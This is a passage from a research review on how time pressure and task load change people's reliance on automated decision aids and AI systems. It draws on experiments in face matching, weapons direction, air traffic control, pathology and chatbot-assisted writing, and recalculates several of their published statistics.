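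Part of this increase arose because hurried participants disagreed with the system more often. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that participants disagreed with it on about 36 per cent of pairs after 2 seconds, compared with about 33 per cent after 10. They switched to the system's answer in about 49 per cent of those disagreements after 2 seconds and about 45 per cent after 10. On these estimates, more frequent disagreement accounts for roughly half of the extra switching, and a greater readiness to switch accounts for the rest.

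Confidence had a much larger effect than time on how often participants switched to the system's answer, and doubt made them more likely to switch whether the system was right or wrong. When they had called their first answer a guess, they switched on 30 per cent of the pairs the system got right and 33 per cent of those it got wrong. When they had called it definite, they switched on 6.7 per cent of each. Seeing the system's answer also raised the share of answers they called definite from 34 to 44 per cent, although they had seen no more of the faces.

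Hua and colleagues conclude that time pressure did not increase the number of system errors people accepted, although they had expected it to. At all three viewing times, some participants who had been right changed their minds when the system was wrong, but the harm was not significantly greater under more time pressure.

This conclusion depends on what "accepted" means. The test compared how far accuracy fell between the first and final answers, so it measured whether hurried people were more likely to abandon a correct answer after seeing the system's advice. Someone who makes the same mistake as the system before seeing its advice also lets the error through, but the test doesn't count this because her accuracy doesn't fall. On the pairs the system got wrong, accuracy averaged over first and final answers fell significantly as viewing time became shorter. The published averages imply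 that participants' final answers caught about a quarter of the system's errors after 2 or 5 seconds of viewing, and somewhat more than a third after 10.

These rough estimates suggest that people left more machine errors uncorrected when they had less time, largely because their own judgement had become worse. For an organisation that relies on the analyst to catch errors, it is as harmful for her to make the same mistake as the software on her own as it is for her to change a correct answer to match the software's. Counting only the cases where people changed their minds would miss the mistakes they made on their own.

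The evidence on people abandoning a correct answer because of the system is also thin. At each viewing time, each participant saw only two images that the system got wrong, and often misjudged those images unaided. Across the experiment, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one only 138 times. The relative fall in accuracy was larger after 2 and 5 seconds than after 10, as originally predicted, so the study can't rule out a real effect. Hua and colleagues kept the errors rare so that the system would be about as accurate as modern ones, and call for a longer experiment with more errors.

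The same researchers had first tested their predictions in an earlier experiment with a different set of faces. The results pointed in the expected direction but were not statistically significant, even though the sample was large. The researchers concluded that the first set was too easy, since participants did so well alone that the system had little room to help them, and they chose harder faces for the second experiment. Their explanation fits what Tunstall and Rice found with easy targets. Still, one experiment showed no reliable effect and the other showed a small one, so the increase in following probably depends a good deal on the difficulty of the task.

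The design also left no chance for verification, because the faces were gone by the time the advice appeared. The experiment can therefore test whether weaker judgement makes people defer more, but it provides little evidence about analysts who can reopen the image. They might catch more errors by looking again, or they might be too busy to do so.

### Why following a good aid more often can help

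Participants in the face-matching experiment switched to the system's answer 1,651 times, and 1,513 of those switches made a wrong answer right, or about eleven helpful switches for each harmful one. The system was so accurate that when its answer differed from a participant's, the participant was usually wrong. Following the system more often therefore produced more right answers and reduced the accuracy lost to hurrying. Accuracy was 4.8 points lower at 2 seconds than at 10 seconds before participants saw the system's answer, and 2.2 points lower after they saw it.

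About 21 per cent of final answers were still wrong. The system's errors can account for at most 7.7 percentage points of that, so in most of these cases participants had kept a wrong answer when the system offered the right one. On average, the switches they made to the system's answer were worthwhile unless accepting one of its errors was more than eleven times as harmful as rejecting one of its correct answers. The difference in harm could be that large if a match puts someone on a target list, but it would be unusual in an ordinary search of passport photographs.

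In the face-matching results, hurried participants working with the system were right 77.6 per cent of the time, while the system alone was right 92.3 per cent. Rice and colleagues suggest that time pressure could make people rely on highly reliable software that they would otherwise use too little, but an organisation that wanted only the highest accuracy would do better to let such a system decide by itself than to hurry its reviewers. If the organisation keeps a reviewer to catch the system's errors, hurrying her makes her less able to recognise them.

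Under time pressure, people looked at less in both experiments that tracked what they uncovered, although in the luggage study this was true only for bags without a weapon. They followed the aid more when it was clearly more accurate than they were under time pressure, as in the face-matching task, where the system was 92.3 per cent accurate and people's first answers after 2 seconds were 62.8 per cent accurate. There was no detectable increase in following in the luggage study, where the aid and the hurried participants were about equally accurate. The evidence that time pressure lets more machine errors through is weaker. It consists of the poorer joint performance with unreliable software in the drone task and participants' lower accuracy on six pairs of faces.

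In the luggage and face-matching experiments, each image had its own time limit, so participants could not save seconds on an easy image to spend on a hard one. Hua and colleagues point out that many workplaces instead have one deadline for all the work, and they cite research in which an overall deadline harmed performance more than a limit on each item. An analyst with forty boxes to review before noon, for example, could spend five minutes on one doubtful box and less on the others, which would help if she can tell which box needs the extra time.

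## What happens when the analyst has more to handle at once?

An analyst's task load can rise even if her deadline stays the same. Her queue can grow from forty boxes to a hundred, or a supervisor can ask her to watch a message channel and answer requests for images while she works through the forty. With a longer queue, she has less time for each box unless someone moves the deadline, but she can still give each one her full attention. The message channel takes attention away from the box on her screen. Most experiments on load use simulated cockpits and control rooms, so their results apply more directly to the added message channel than to the longer queue.

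### Busy officers accepted more advice that they distrusted

*Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (Daly, 2002) tested whether people with more to handle accept more advice from software they have reason to doubt. The participants, 33 officers and seven cadets, played a weapons director, who sits in a radar aircraft and sends fighters against enemy planes. None had done the job before, so Daly first gave them two practice rounds of about 15 minutes. They could direct each aircraft by hand, which took at least three mouse clicks and some positioning on the map, or accept the software's recommendations, which took one click each or a single menu command for all the current ones.

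Half the participants had a heavy workload, with about 2.5 times as many forces to control and to fight as the other half. Afterwards, 85 per cent of the heavy-workload group called their workload high, and 90 per cent of the other group called theirs low.

Just before the simulation, Daly also warned half the people at each load, in writing, that an attack had hit the software and that its recommendations had become about 15 per cent less effective and reliable. The others read that all systems were working. Everyone rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 6, once before this briefing and once after the simulation. Each column of the table shows the results for ten people.

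| | No warning, light load | No warning, heavy load | Warning, light load | Warning, heavy load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 82% | 84% | 42% | 62% |
| Lowest and highest individual rate | 63% and 100% | 61% and 100% | 0% and 66% | 42% and 78% |
| Trust before the briefing | 4.99 | 5.00 | 5.29 | 4.93 |
| Trust after the simulation | 4.72 | 4.90 | 3.54 | 3.38 |

Biros, Daly and Gunsch published an experiment on this question in 2004 as *The Influence of Task Load and Automation Trust on Deception Detection*. Among participants who had read a warning, trust was similarly low under light and heavy loads, but those with a light load accepted fewer than half of the recommendations, while those with a heavy load accepted about three in five. Among those who had read no warning, load made almost no difference. Daly suggests that the busy participants had lost some of their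 overview of the battle and gave up the slower manual method to keep a feeling of control.

The heavy load probably also put people under more time pressure. The battle continued whether or not they kept up, and each recommendation was open for only a limited time, so someone with 2.5 times as many forces had less time for each. The experiment therefore can't separate the effects of having more to watch and having less time.

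### Forty people are few for this comparison

The 20-point difference between the two warned groups is statistically significant by the test Daly used, which adjusts for comparing every pair of groups. However, the true difference could be anywhere from about 2 to 37 points.

Daly's broader claim is that load changes how far people act on their trust in the software. If so, the 20-point rise among the warned participants should be reliably larger than the 2-point rise among the others. Daly does not report a test of this, so the test here is a new calculation from his published averages and standard errors. The two rises differ by 18 percentage points, with a standard error of 9.2 points, which gives a t value of 1.98. With 36 degrees of freedom (40 people minus four group averages), t has to reach 2.03 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the difference falls just short.

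The result falls just short of statistical significance. It is compatible with both no difference and a difference of about 37 points, and most of the compatible values support his claim.

The result also depends heavily on one participant, who had a light load, read the warning and accepted no recommendations. Without that person, the group's average rises from 42 to 46 per cent and the t value for the broader claim drops to about 1.7. The difference between the two warned groups shrinks to 15 points and narrowly misses the threshold Daly used. There is no good reason to exclude someone for refusing advice from software that may have been hacked. But someone should repeat the experiment with more people, because one participant in forty can determine whether a finding is significant.

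The groups without a warning also had little room to accept more, because they already accepted over 80 per cent of recommendations. Among people who had read the warning, heavy load reduced the share of recommendations they rejected from 58 to 38 per cent, or by about a third. Among the others, that share fell from 18 to 16 per cent, or by about a tenth. This still fits the claim that load matters more to people with doubts, but the contrast is less striking in these proportional terms than in percentage points (20 against 2).

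The evidence better supports the simpler conclusion that heavy load raised acceptance. Averaged over people with and without the warning, the rise was about 11 points (t = 2.35), which is significant at the 5 per cent level. Most of that rise came from the people who had read the warning.

The individual results in the thesis also show more directly whether load weakens the link between trust and acceptance. Across all 40 people, the correlation between the two was 0.68, but much of it arose because the warning lowered both. Comparing people only with others in their own group removes that effect and gives a correlation of about 0.64 at light load and 0.08 at heavy load. People who trusted the software more therefore tended to accept more of its advice at light load, but hardly at all at heavy load. With only 20 people at each load, this difference could again be chance.

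### More acceptance without a record of checking

The heavily loaded participants may have accepted more advice even though they checked it no less. According to the warning, the map display still worked correctly, so people could check a recommendation against the aircraft's positions, but nobody recorded whether they did. A busy participant might have glanced at the map, judged a recommendation sound and accepted it because accepting it saved several clicks.

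A weapons director in the simulation who turns down a recommendation has to do the work by hand, so rejecting takes more effort than accepting, even for someone who has already checked. Load could therefore raise acceptance just by making manual control too demanding. An analyst usually confirms or rejects a box with one click either way, so only the checking takes extra time. In the cost-benefit model, load makes her accept more because checking becomes too demanding.

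Participants had to click to accept a recommendation, so the log contains no automatic acceptances like those in the drone task by Liu and colleagues. A participant who was too busy to respond would have lowered the acceptance rate. However, one click on the menu could accept several recommendations, perhaps including some the participant had not read. Daly analysed the total share accepted and did not separate these cases.

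The busy participants did not necessarily make more errors, either. Daly had wanted to tamper with the information during the simulation, but his computers were not powerful enough to run the software that way. The attack described in the briefing never happened, and nothing corrupted the recommendations in any group, so people who accepted more of them despite the warning did not let any planted errors through.

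Suppose he had been able to corrupt 15 of every 100 recommendations. If people could not tell good ones from bad, those with a light load, who accepted 42 per cent, would have accepted about 36 good and 6 bad ones. Those with a heavy load, who accepted 62 per cent, would have accepted about 53 good and 9 bad ones. The extra load would have led to 17 more good decisions and three more bad ones. If the lightly loaded people had instead used their spare time to check everything they accepted, all 42 could have been good, and the heavy load could have added as many as nine errors. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much people checked.

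Daly points out that an enemy could exploit the effect by corrupting the recommendations given to people who are too busy to work without them. That seems plausible, and the same risk would apply to an analyst whose software has started marking decoys as vehicles during a crisis. To test this, researchers would have to plant bad recommendations and measure how many people accept at each workload.

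### Other tasks draw attention from what the software misses

So far the analyst has had a recommendation in front of her. To avoid an omission error, such as missing the vehicle under netting, she has to keep checking parts of the image that seem to need no attention, and other tasks can make her stop checking them.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested this with 40 people in a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They had to notice any malfunctions that the routine missed. The share it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

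When people monitored an automated routine while doing manual tasks, those whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing its failures after about 20 minutes than those whose routine varied in reliability. Both groups had the same manual tasks, so workload alone can't explain the difference. When monitoring was the only task, people noticed failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability was constant.

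This is better evidence of reduced monitoring than a comparison between busy and idle people, because busy people may perform worse at everything. It also suggests that the analysts most at risk are those who answer messages while using the same detector for weeks, since they resemble the group that missed most failures. An analyst with a single queue and no other duties is closer to the people who only monitored. But a vehicle under netting may be much harder to see than a malfunction on a simulated panel. The experiment also compared one task with several, so it doesn't show what happens when a queue grows from 40 boxes to 100.

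Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic, a task that is in some ways closer to the analyst's. The students accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off those leaving it and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. For half the students, the software highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student judged which pairs would conflict. For the other half, the software resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft higher.

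Both versions failed on six of the 30 conflicts. The version with highlighting left these pairs unmarked, the other left them unresolved, and the student had to notice them without help. The highlights are like the boxes on the depot image. The software marks possible conflicts but misses some real ones, and a person decides which of the marked ones are real.

Every three minutes the simulation paused and the students rated their workload from 1 to 10. For each software failure, the researchers averaged the two preceding ratings and compared the result with the student's average over the whole session. When students' workload was one point above their average, their odds of catching the failure were lower by a factor of 1.75. For a student who usually catches 80 per cent of failures (odds of 4 to 1), one extra point of workload would lower the odds to about 2.3 to 1, or 70 per cent.

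Students rated their workload before the failures occurred, so missing a conflict could not have raised the rating used to predict it. Comparing students with themselves also avoids a common problem with questionnaires, that two people may rate the same workload differently. Across the whole sample, students who generally reported more workload than others were no worse at catching failures. A manager who compared workload scores between analysts could therefore overlook the risk that each analyst misses more failures in her busy hours than in her quiet ones.

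Higher workload went with more missed software failures, but Griffiths and colleagues measured workload and did not control it. A student may have felt busier because traffic was heavier, because she was tired or because she had fallen behind, and each of these could make her miss conflicts. Greater tiredness also went with more missed failures, and students who felt busier tended to feel more tired. All the students used automation during the sessions that counted, so the results can't show whether higher workload made them rely more on the software or made them worse at spotting conflicts.

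The finding is also less certain than the sample size suggests. In an earlier study led by Griffiths, 102 students used the version that resolves conflicts automatically, and workload did not predict how they dealt with failures. The later study tested whether workload, fatigue, trust and engagement predicted accuracy and speed. Its main analysis includes 24 tests, and we would expect about one to be significant by chance alone. Four were significant, all for accuracy. The researchers think workload may have mattered in the later study because its students reported a higher workload, which would make an effect easier to detect.

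### Busy people may also ignore the machine

Analysts who stop checking machine outputs under a heavy load may accept more of them or fewer, depending on how good they think the software is. An organisation therefore can't reliably tell from the acceptance rate alone when its analysts have stopped checking.

Suppose an analyst receives 100 alerts from each of two programs, and 90 of the first program's alerts are right but only 30 of the second's. If she has time to check them all and makes no mistakes, she accepts 90 from the first and 30 from the second. When she is too busy to check any, she might accept everything from the first and ignore everything from the second. Her acceptance rate then rises from 90 to 100 per cent for the first program and falls from 30 per cent to zero for the second. As a result, she accepts ten false alerts from the first and misses 30 real events from the second.

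In their experiments with imperfect alarms, Manzey and colleagues predicted that an additional task would make people act directly on more of the alarms that were usually right and ignore more of those that were usually wrong. They found that the additional task affected the benefit of being able to check, which supports the idea that load changes how people deal with alarms but doesn't show that people act on more false ones.

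Feeling busy can also go with lower trust in a machine. Pearson, Welk and colleagues, in *Differences in Trust between Human and Automated Decision Aids*, asked 126 students to choose the safest of three routes for a military convoy. A computer map showed past bomb sites and enemy territory, which pointed to one route, while an intelligence officer recommended another in a 30-second video. After choosing, the students rated their trust in each source and their workload. Those who reported a higher workload trusted the map less.

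Workload accounted for only about 5 per cent of the differences in trust in the map. *In Automation We Trust?* (Pearson, Welk and Mayhorn, 2016) reports nearly the same result, but apparently from the same 126 students, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

All the students made the same single decision, and the researchers varied only whether the map and the video were shown together or one after the other. The study therefore compares students who found the task hard with students who found it easy. Distrust may have caused the higher workload, because a student who doubted the map had to decide whether to believe it or the officer.

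The workload ratings were also unreliable. Researchers often use Cronbach's alpha to measure how well a questionnaire's items agree with each other, and a value close to 1 means they agree well. Daly treated values above 0.7 as strong, and his trust questionnaire reached 0.80 before the briefing and 0.92 after the simulation. For the workload questionnaire in the convoy study, alpha was only 0.49. Pearson and colleagues suspect that some questions, such as one about physical effort, made little sense for a task done with a mouse. Poor agreement usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is, so the real one could be stronger. It also makes it harder to know what the high-scoring students had in common.

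The most important result for an analyst is that the students' choice of route, which showed which source they followed, did not differ significantly with workload, even though their trust did. The convoy study is evidence that people who feel busier say they trust software less, but not clear evidence that they follow it less.

### Why trust and use come apart

The lower trust in the convoy study need not conflict with the higher acceptance among the busy weapons directors, who also distrusted their software after the warning. People with too much to do may use software they distrust because they can't manage without it.

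Experienced pilots may do the same. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators did four tasks at once: system monitoring, communications, target tracking and resource management. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so if their performance on it dropped too far.

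The aviators' workload predicted whether they followed the prompts. On the simulator's rating scale, it averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Neither their general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this automation predicted how much they used it. They also used it about equally whether its designed reliability was 70 or 90 per cent. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels may have seemed good enough to busy people.

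Finding no link between trust and use among 17 aviators is weak evidence that none exists. If each aviator had one trust score and one use score, the correlation between them would have to reach about 0.48 to be significant. The link among the lightly loaded weapons directors was stronger than that, but many real effects are smaller. Still, the aviators always had four tasks to handle, and their result is consistent with that of the weapons directors, whose trust also had little to do with their acceptance when their load was heavy.

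The aviators' results provide little evidence about the effect of task load. Ranes and colleagues compared two sequences of difficulty, 3-9-6-9-3 and 9-3-9-6-9. These average 6 and 7.2, so the comparison mainly concerns the order of easy and hard periods, which made no significant difference to how much the aviators used the automation. The link between workload and following prompts relies on the aviators' own ratings of their workload, and an aviator who was falling badly behind had good reason both to report a high workload and to accept help.

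Accepting help also seems to have been a good decision. Each additional 10 per cent of the time with automation switched on was associated with a task score about one point higher. The aviators handed over target tracking, which would otherwise demand continuous attention, in 51 of 68 trials, but handed over communications in only 25. An analyst who accepts a label without checking it also saves time, but she may pass on a false claim about what is at the depot. The aviation study did not count such errors.

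Higher trust can accompany better monitoring. In the air traffic study by Griffiths and colleagues, students were more likely to catch the software's next failure when their trust had risen above their own average. The researchers suggest that these students had learned to predict when the software would work. If so, their higher trust partly reflected knowledge of its limits. A high trust rating from a busy analyst could therefore mean that she has stopped checking the software's outputs or that she knows which ones need checking.

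The effort each option takes may explain more of the differences between these results. For the weapons directors, accepting advice meant less manual work. For the aviators, following a prompt removed one of four simultaneous tasks. In the convoy study, the students had to interpret the map themselves, while the officer stated his recommendation in the video. Pearson and colleagues suggest that people under a high workload may distrust an automated source because they have too little capacity left to judge whether it deserves trust. If busy people prefer whichever source takes the least effort to use, they would accept the recommendations, follow the prompts and rely less on the map. This remains a hypothesis, because no experiment has compared the three situations directly and the students' choice of route did not clearly show such a preference.

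An organisation could use imagery software to test whether effort determines what busy analysts do. In one version, every box the software draws goes into the briefing unless the analyst removes it. In the other, a box goes in only after she confirms it. Both versions use the same images and boxes, and checking takes equally long. If effort is the deciding factor, a heavier load should raise acceptance in the first version and lower it in the second, and analysts should open fewer images in both.

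## Does a deadline make people accept wrong advice in slower judgements?

An analyst can confirm a box around a vehicle in seconds, but she needs much longer to explain why vehicles have gathered at the depot, because she has to weigh a photograph against an intercepted message and a report that may be out of date. If software suggests an explanation, she usually has time to test some of the reasons behind it, even with a deadline. But she may test fewer when she is hurried, or stop at the first explanation that fits.

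### Logic puzzles against the clock

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) turned this kind of judgement into a puzzle in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. People recruited online played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of rules. One rule might be that brain fog leads to low blood pressure, and another that low blood pressure combined with thirst, migraine and bloating calls for tranquillisers. Participants had to choose one medicine for each alien, and the screen showed everything they needed to check an answer.

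A simulated AI system recommended a medicine and named the intermediate symptom that led to it. Its recommendation was the best one about 60 per cent of the time and wrong about 20 per cent of the time. Otherwise it was second best, meaning the medicine worked but addressed fewer of the alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, the second best 0.5 and a wrong one 0, so the system alone averaged 0.70.

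Some participants saw the recommendation with the puzzle, while others answered first, then saw it and could revise. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without advice, and a smaller group never got advice. Hurried participants saw a clock for the whole session and a 60-second clock for each puzzle. The puzzle clock turned red at zero, but they could keep working. Those who had answered first got another 20 seconds to revise.

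In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. Overreliance here is the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that matched the participant's final answer. The table gives the result without clocks first.

| | Seconds per puzzle | Score | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice first | 76 → 41 | 0.77 → 0.74 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first | 79 → 55 | 0.79 → 0.76 | 36% → 44% |
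| Mixture | 76 → 54 | 0.73 → 0.73 | 50% → 44% |
| No advice | 86 → 44 | 0.66 → 0.51 | – |

The rise of 18 percentage points among people who saw the advice first is statistically significant, and the published standard errors imply a range of about 7 to 29 points. Their scores hardly fell under time pressure, because a second-best medicine still earned half marks and following the system gave the best answer on most puzzles. But they worked much faster, so the number of errors they passed on in a given time rose more than the percentage did. In 20 minutes, an unhurried person finished about 16 puzzles and gave two or three answers that matched a wrong or second-best recommendation. A hurried person finished about 29 puzzles and gave about seven such answers.

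Under time pressure, people who answered before seeing the advice overrelied on it significantly less than those who saw it first. This doesn't show that answering first protects people from the effect of a deadline, because the deadline may have affected both groups equally. Overreliance rose by 8 points among people who answered first and by 18 points among those who saw the advice first, but both the 8-point rise and the difference between the two rises could be due to chance.

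As in the face-matching task, some hurried people may have reached the machine's wrong answer on their own, since the scores of people without advice fell from 0.66 to 0.51. Others may have checked a second-best recommendation, found that the medicine worked and stopped there. Swaroop and colleagues included such recommendations because people could verify them easily and so accept them too readily. An analyst can make the same mistake by confirming that the software's explanation fits the evidence without looking for one that fits better. The experiment recorded how long people took but not which rules they read, so it is unclear how many participants stopped after finding that the medicine worked.

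### The hurry outlasted the clock

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the clocks on and off between four five-minute blocks. Among people who saw the advice first, the rate of overreliance was 51 per cent with the clocks off and 56 per cent with them on. The researchers had predicted an increase, but the difference was not statistically significant.

After working against the clock, participants kept up much the same pace without it. In the unhurried blocks, those who saw the advice first took 48 seconds per puzzle, compared with 76 seconds for the people in the later experiment who never saw a clock. This made the unhurried blocks a poor baseline, so the researchers gave each person only one condition in the later experiment. Students in the target-detection task by Rice and colleagues also kept a habit they had learned under time pressure, but the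 aid they used was far more accurate than the system in the puzzle study.

Swaroop and colleagues also expected that people who overrelied on the advice early would tend to do so later, and this held in both experiments. They expected the mixture group, who saw the advice first on only some puzzles, to overrely on it more than people who always saw it first. This held without the clocks but not with them, perhaps because hurried people already overrelied so much.

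### Planners who were too rushed to ask for help

Advice appeared automatically in the puzzles, but participants had to ask for it in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues. The participants, mostly MIT students, had five minutes to match missiles with missions. They could do this by hand or call an automated planner, which they knew would give a valid but probably imperfect plan. In one of the two scenarios, new instructions reversed the missions' order of priority after three and a half minutes, leaving participants 90 seconds to plan again.

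The researchers analysed data from 16 people. The odds of calling the planner more often were about twice as high in the scenario with the late change (95 per cent confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). For someone with an even chance of calling the planner, this would raise the chance to about 67 per cent, with an interval from 54 to 77 per cent.

People turned to the planner more often, but time pressure may not be the only reason. The late change gave them a second plan to make, and someone who calls the planner once for each plan will call it more often even without time pressure. A fairer comparison would reverse the priorities in both scenarios and give one group plenty of time to respond.

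The change had no significant effect on how well people did or on the sequences of actions they used. Some participants said afterwards that they should have called the planner once the orders changed but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Others refused to use it because they didn't know how it worked or thought they could do better. The best result in the scenario with the late change came from someone who accepted the automated plan as good enough and used the time this saved to improve it.

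### Pathologists moved further but did not change sides more often

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of cells that were tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they saw the same images again with an estimate from a real AI system, which detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made substantial errors in the rest. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

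Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that line. They then looked for cases in which a person's first estimate, made alone, was correct, but the system was wrong and so was the person's second estimate. There were 19 such reversals among 280 estimates both with and without the countdown, or about 7 per cent each. With so few cases, the countdown could still have raised or lowered the rate by about four percentage points.

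The 7 per cent is a share of all the assisted estimates, including those where the system was right, so the rate among cases where it could mislead must be higher. But some reversals may have had nothing to do with the system. People who judge the same image two weeks apart don't always give the same answer, and an estimate close to the 25 per cent line can easily cross it.

The countdown did move people's estimates further toward the system's. Rosbach and colleagues divided the change in a person's estimate by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the system's estimate. A score of 0 means the estimate did not change, and 1 means it ended up matching the system's. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a significant difference. If a pathologist first says 20 per cent and the system says 40, these scores put her second estimate at 29.6 per cent without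 the countdown and 30.8 per cent with it.

Even that small increase may not be entirely due to deference. First estimates were less accurate with the countdown, and the score counts any change between rounds, including ordinary inconsistency. A separate statistical model that accounts for the direction of change also gave the system's estimate more weight under time pressure (0.48 against 0.41). But in such a model, less reliable first estimates would also receive less weight, which would raise the weight of the system's estimate.

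Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the countdown made reversals more serious, though no more frequent. In the 19 hurried reversals, the final estimate was on average 27.8 points from the truth, compared with 19.4 in the 19 unhurried ones. They did not report a significance test for this difference. A rough calculation from the published spreads puts it at 8.4 points, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

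The software reduced the average error from 13.6 to 11.7 points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it. But when people followed the software's advice across the 25 per cent line, they reversed 38 correct judgements and only 29 incorrect ones. Average error can therefore fall while more decisions at an important threshold go wrong.

Two earlier papers use the same 28 people, so they do not confirm the result independently. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reported the reversals first. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) found that people followed the system more when it repeated their own mistake. The countdown seemed to weaken this tendency even as it increased reliance overall, perhaps because hurried people compared the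 system's estimate with their own less carefully.

### It matters which step the deadline shortens

A deadline can cut the time an analyst has to study the evidence before she sees any advice, or the time she has afterwards to decide what to do with it. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) varied the two separately in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in this study, less time to study the evidence did not consistently increase reliance, while less time to revise an answer usually reduced it.

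The second result makes sense if hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. Participants in Cao's study had given their own answer before they saw the advice, so keeping it took no effort. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people had less time to look but unlimited time to revise, and they switched to the machine's answer more often. An analyst who starts with the machine's label on the screen can keep the machine's answer with no effort. The larger rise in overreliance among puzzle solvers who saw the advice first fits this idea, although that comparison was inconclusive.

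Soldiers who get advice about an attack may face both kinds of pressure at once. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 cadets and officers at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. In each scenario they had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, sometimes with a recommendation from an AI system. Some scenarios had a clear answer, but in others an attack could kill civilians and holding back could endanger allied troops.

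The researchers expected time pressure to make participants rely more on the AI system, but they do not report how often people agreed with it. They report only that the type of scenario affected how often people attacked. Participants attacked 96 per cent of the time when an attack was clearly justified, 2 per cent when it was clearly wrong and 60 per cent in the dilemmas. The dilemmas also had no correct answer, so they could not show whether someone had accepted bad advice.

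Participants did feel less responsible under time pressure. On a scale from -100 to 100, their average rating was 70.8 with 4 seconds and 73.3 with 15. The AI system made a larger difference, lowering the average from 75.2 without it to 69.1 with it. Salatino and colleagues take the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance, but people can feel less responsible simply because they had no time to think. They also cite an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft that measured errors directly. In that experiment, people caught fewer of an automated adviser's mistakes with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

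### Few experiments test current AI systems against a deadline

Many analysts now ask a language model to summarise documents or draft an assessment, but few published experiments vary the deadline for such work and also record what people check. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) tabulated earlier experiments on thinking and learning that varied time in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*. The only one with a tight limit did not involve a language model.

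Their own preregistered experiment comes closest to written intelligence analysis. The 393 participants played city councillors deciding whether to accept an offer from a company that had polluted the town's water. They had 10 or 30 minutes to read seven documents, some of them irrelevant or untrustworthy, and write an essay justifying their decision. Some could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken, either throughout or only during the first or last third of the time. Others had no chatbot. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of whether a source was trustworthy, and lost points for errors such as invented facts.

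The table compares people who had the chatbot throughout with those who never had it. The recall score is the number of the seven documents that participants could summarise afterwards.

| | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Essay score, chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Essay score, no chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |
| Recall score, chatbot throughout | 1.85 | 2.03 |
| Recall score, no chatbot | 2.11 | 2.99 |
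| Sources correctly judged for trustworthiness, chatbot throughout | 28% | 34% |
| Sources correctly judged for trustworthiness, no chatbot | 35% | 44% |

The chatbot seemed to help people who had 10 minutes and hinder those who had 30. The researchers found strong evidence that its effect depended on the time available, but neither difference in essay scores was significant on its own. Among people who had 30 minutes, those with the chatbot remembered significantly less and were significantly worse at recognising which sources to trust than those without it.

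People who had a chatbot from the start consulted hardly any more documents while writing when they had 30 minutes instead of 10, whereas those who began on their own consulted many more. The deadline therefore does not seem to be the main reason why people with a chatbot read little. Those who started with the chatbot also added almost no valid arguments that it had not given them. An analyst who starts from a machine's summary may therefore keep relying on it even when given more time.

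This experiment did not measure how often people accepted wrong advice. The researchers found no case in their tests where the chatbot misrepresented a document, and they did not plant any errors. Opening a document while writing also does not show that a person checked one of the chatbot's claims against it.

In *PaperTrail* (2026), participants were asked to complete tasks in about 20 minutes using a tool that links a language model's claims to evidence in scholarly papers. More than half named lack of time as an obstacle, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". This is her own explanation, not a comparison between people given more and less time. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an experiment that logs the web pages people visit to check a chatbot's answers, but it examines the chatbot's warmth and the users' characteristics, not deadlines.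 Researchers could add planted errors and two time limits to an experiment of this kind to test whether a deadline makes people check current AI systems less and miss more of the systems' errors.

### People may differ more than deadlines do

A deadline most clearly increased acceptance of wrong advice among puzzle solvers who saw the advice first, from 41 to 59 per cent. That rise is about two thirds of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people differ from each other. In the earlier version of the experiment, the rise was only about a seventh of a standard deviation. The pathologists' shift towards the system was just under half a standard deviation, and their rate of reversals did not change.

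Even for the largest of these effects, the hurried and unhurried groups overlap a lot. If overreliance follows a roughly bell-shaped distribution, a randomly chosen puzzle solver under time pressure overrelied more than a randomly chosen one without it in only about two out of three pairs.

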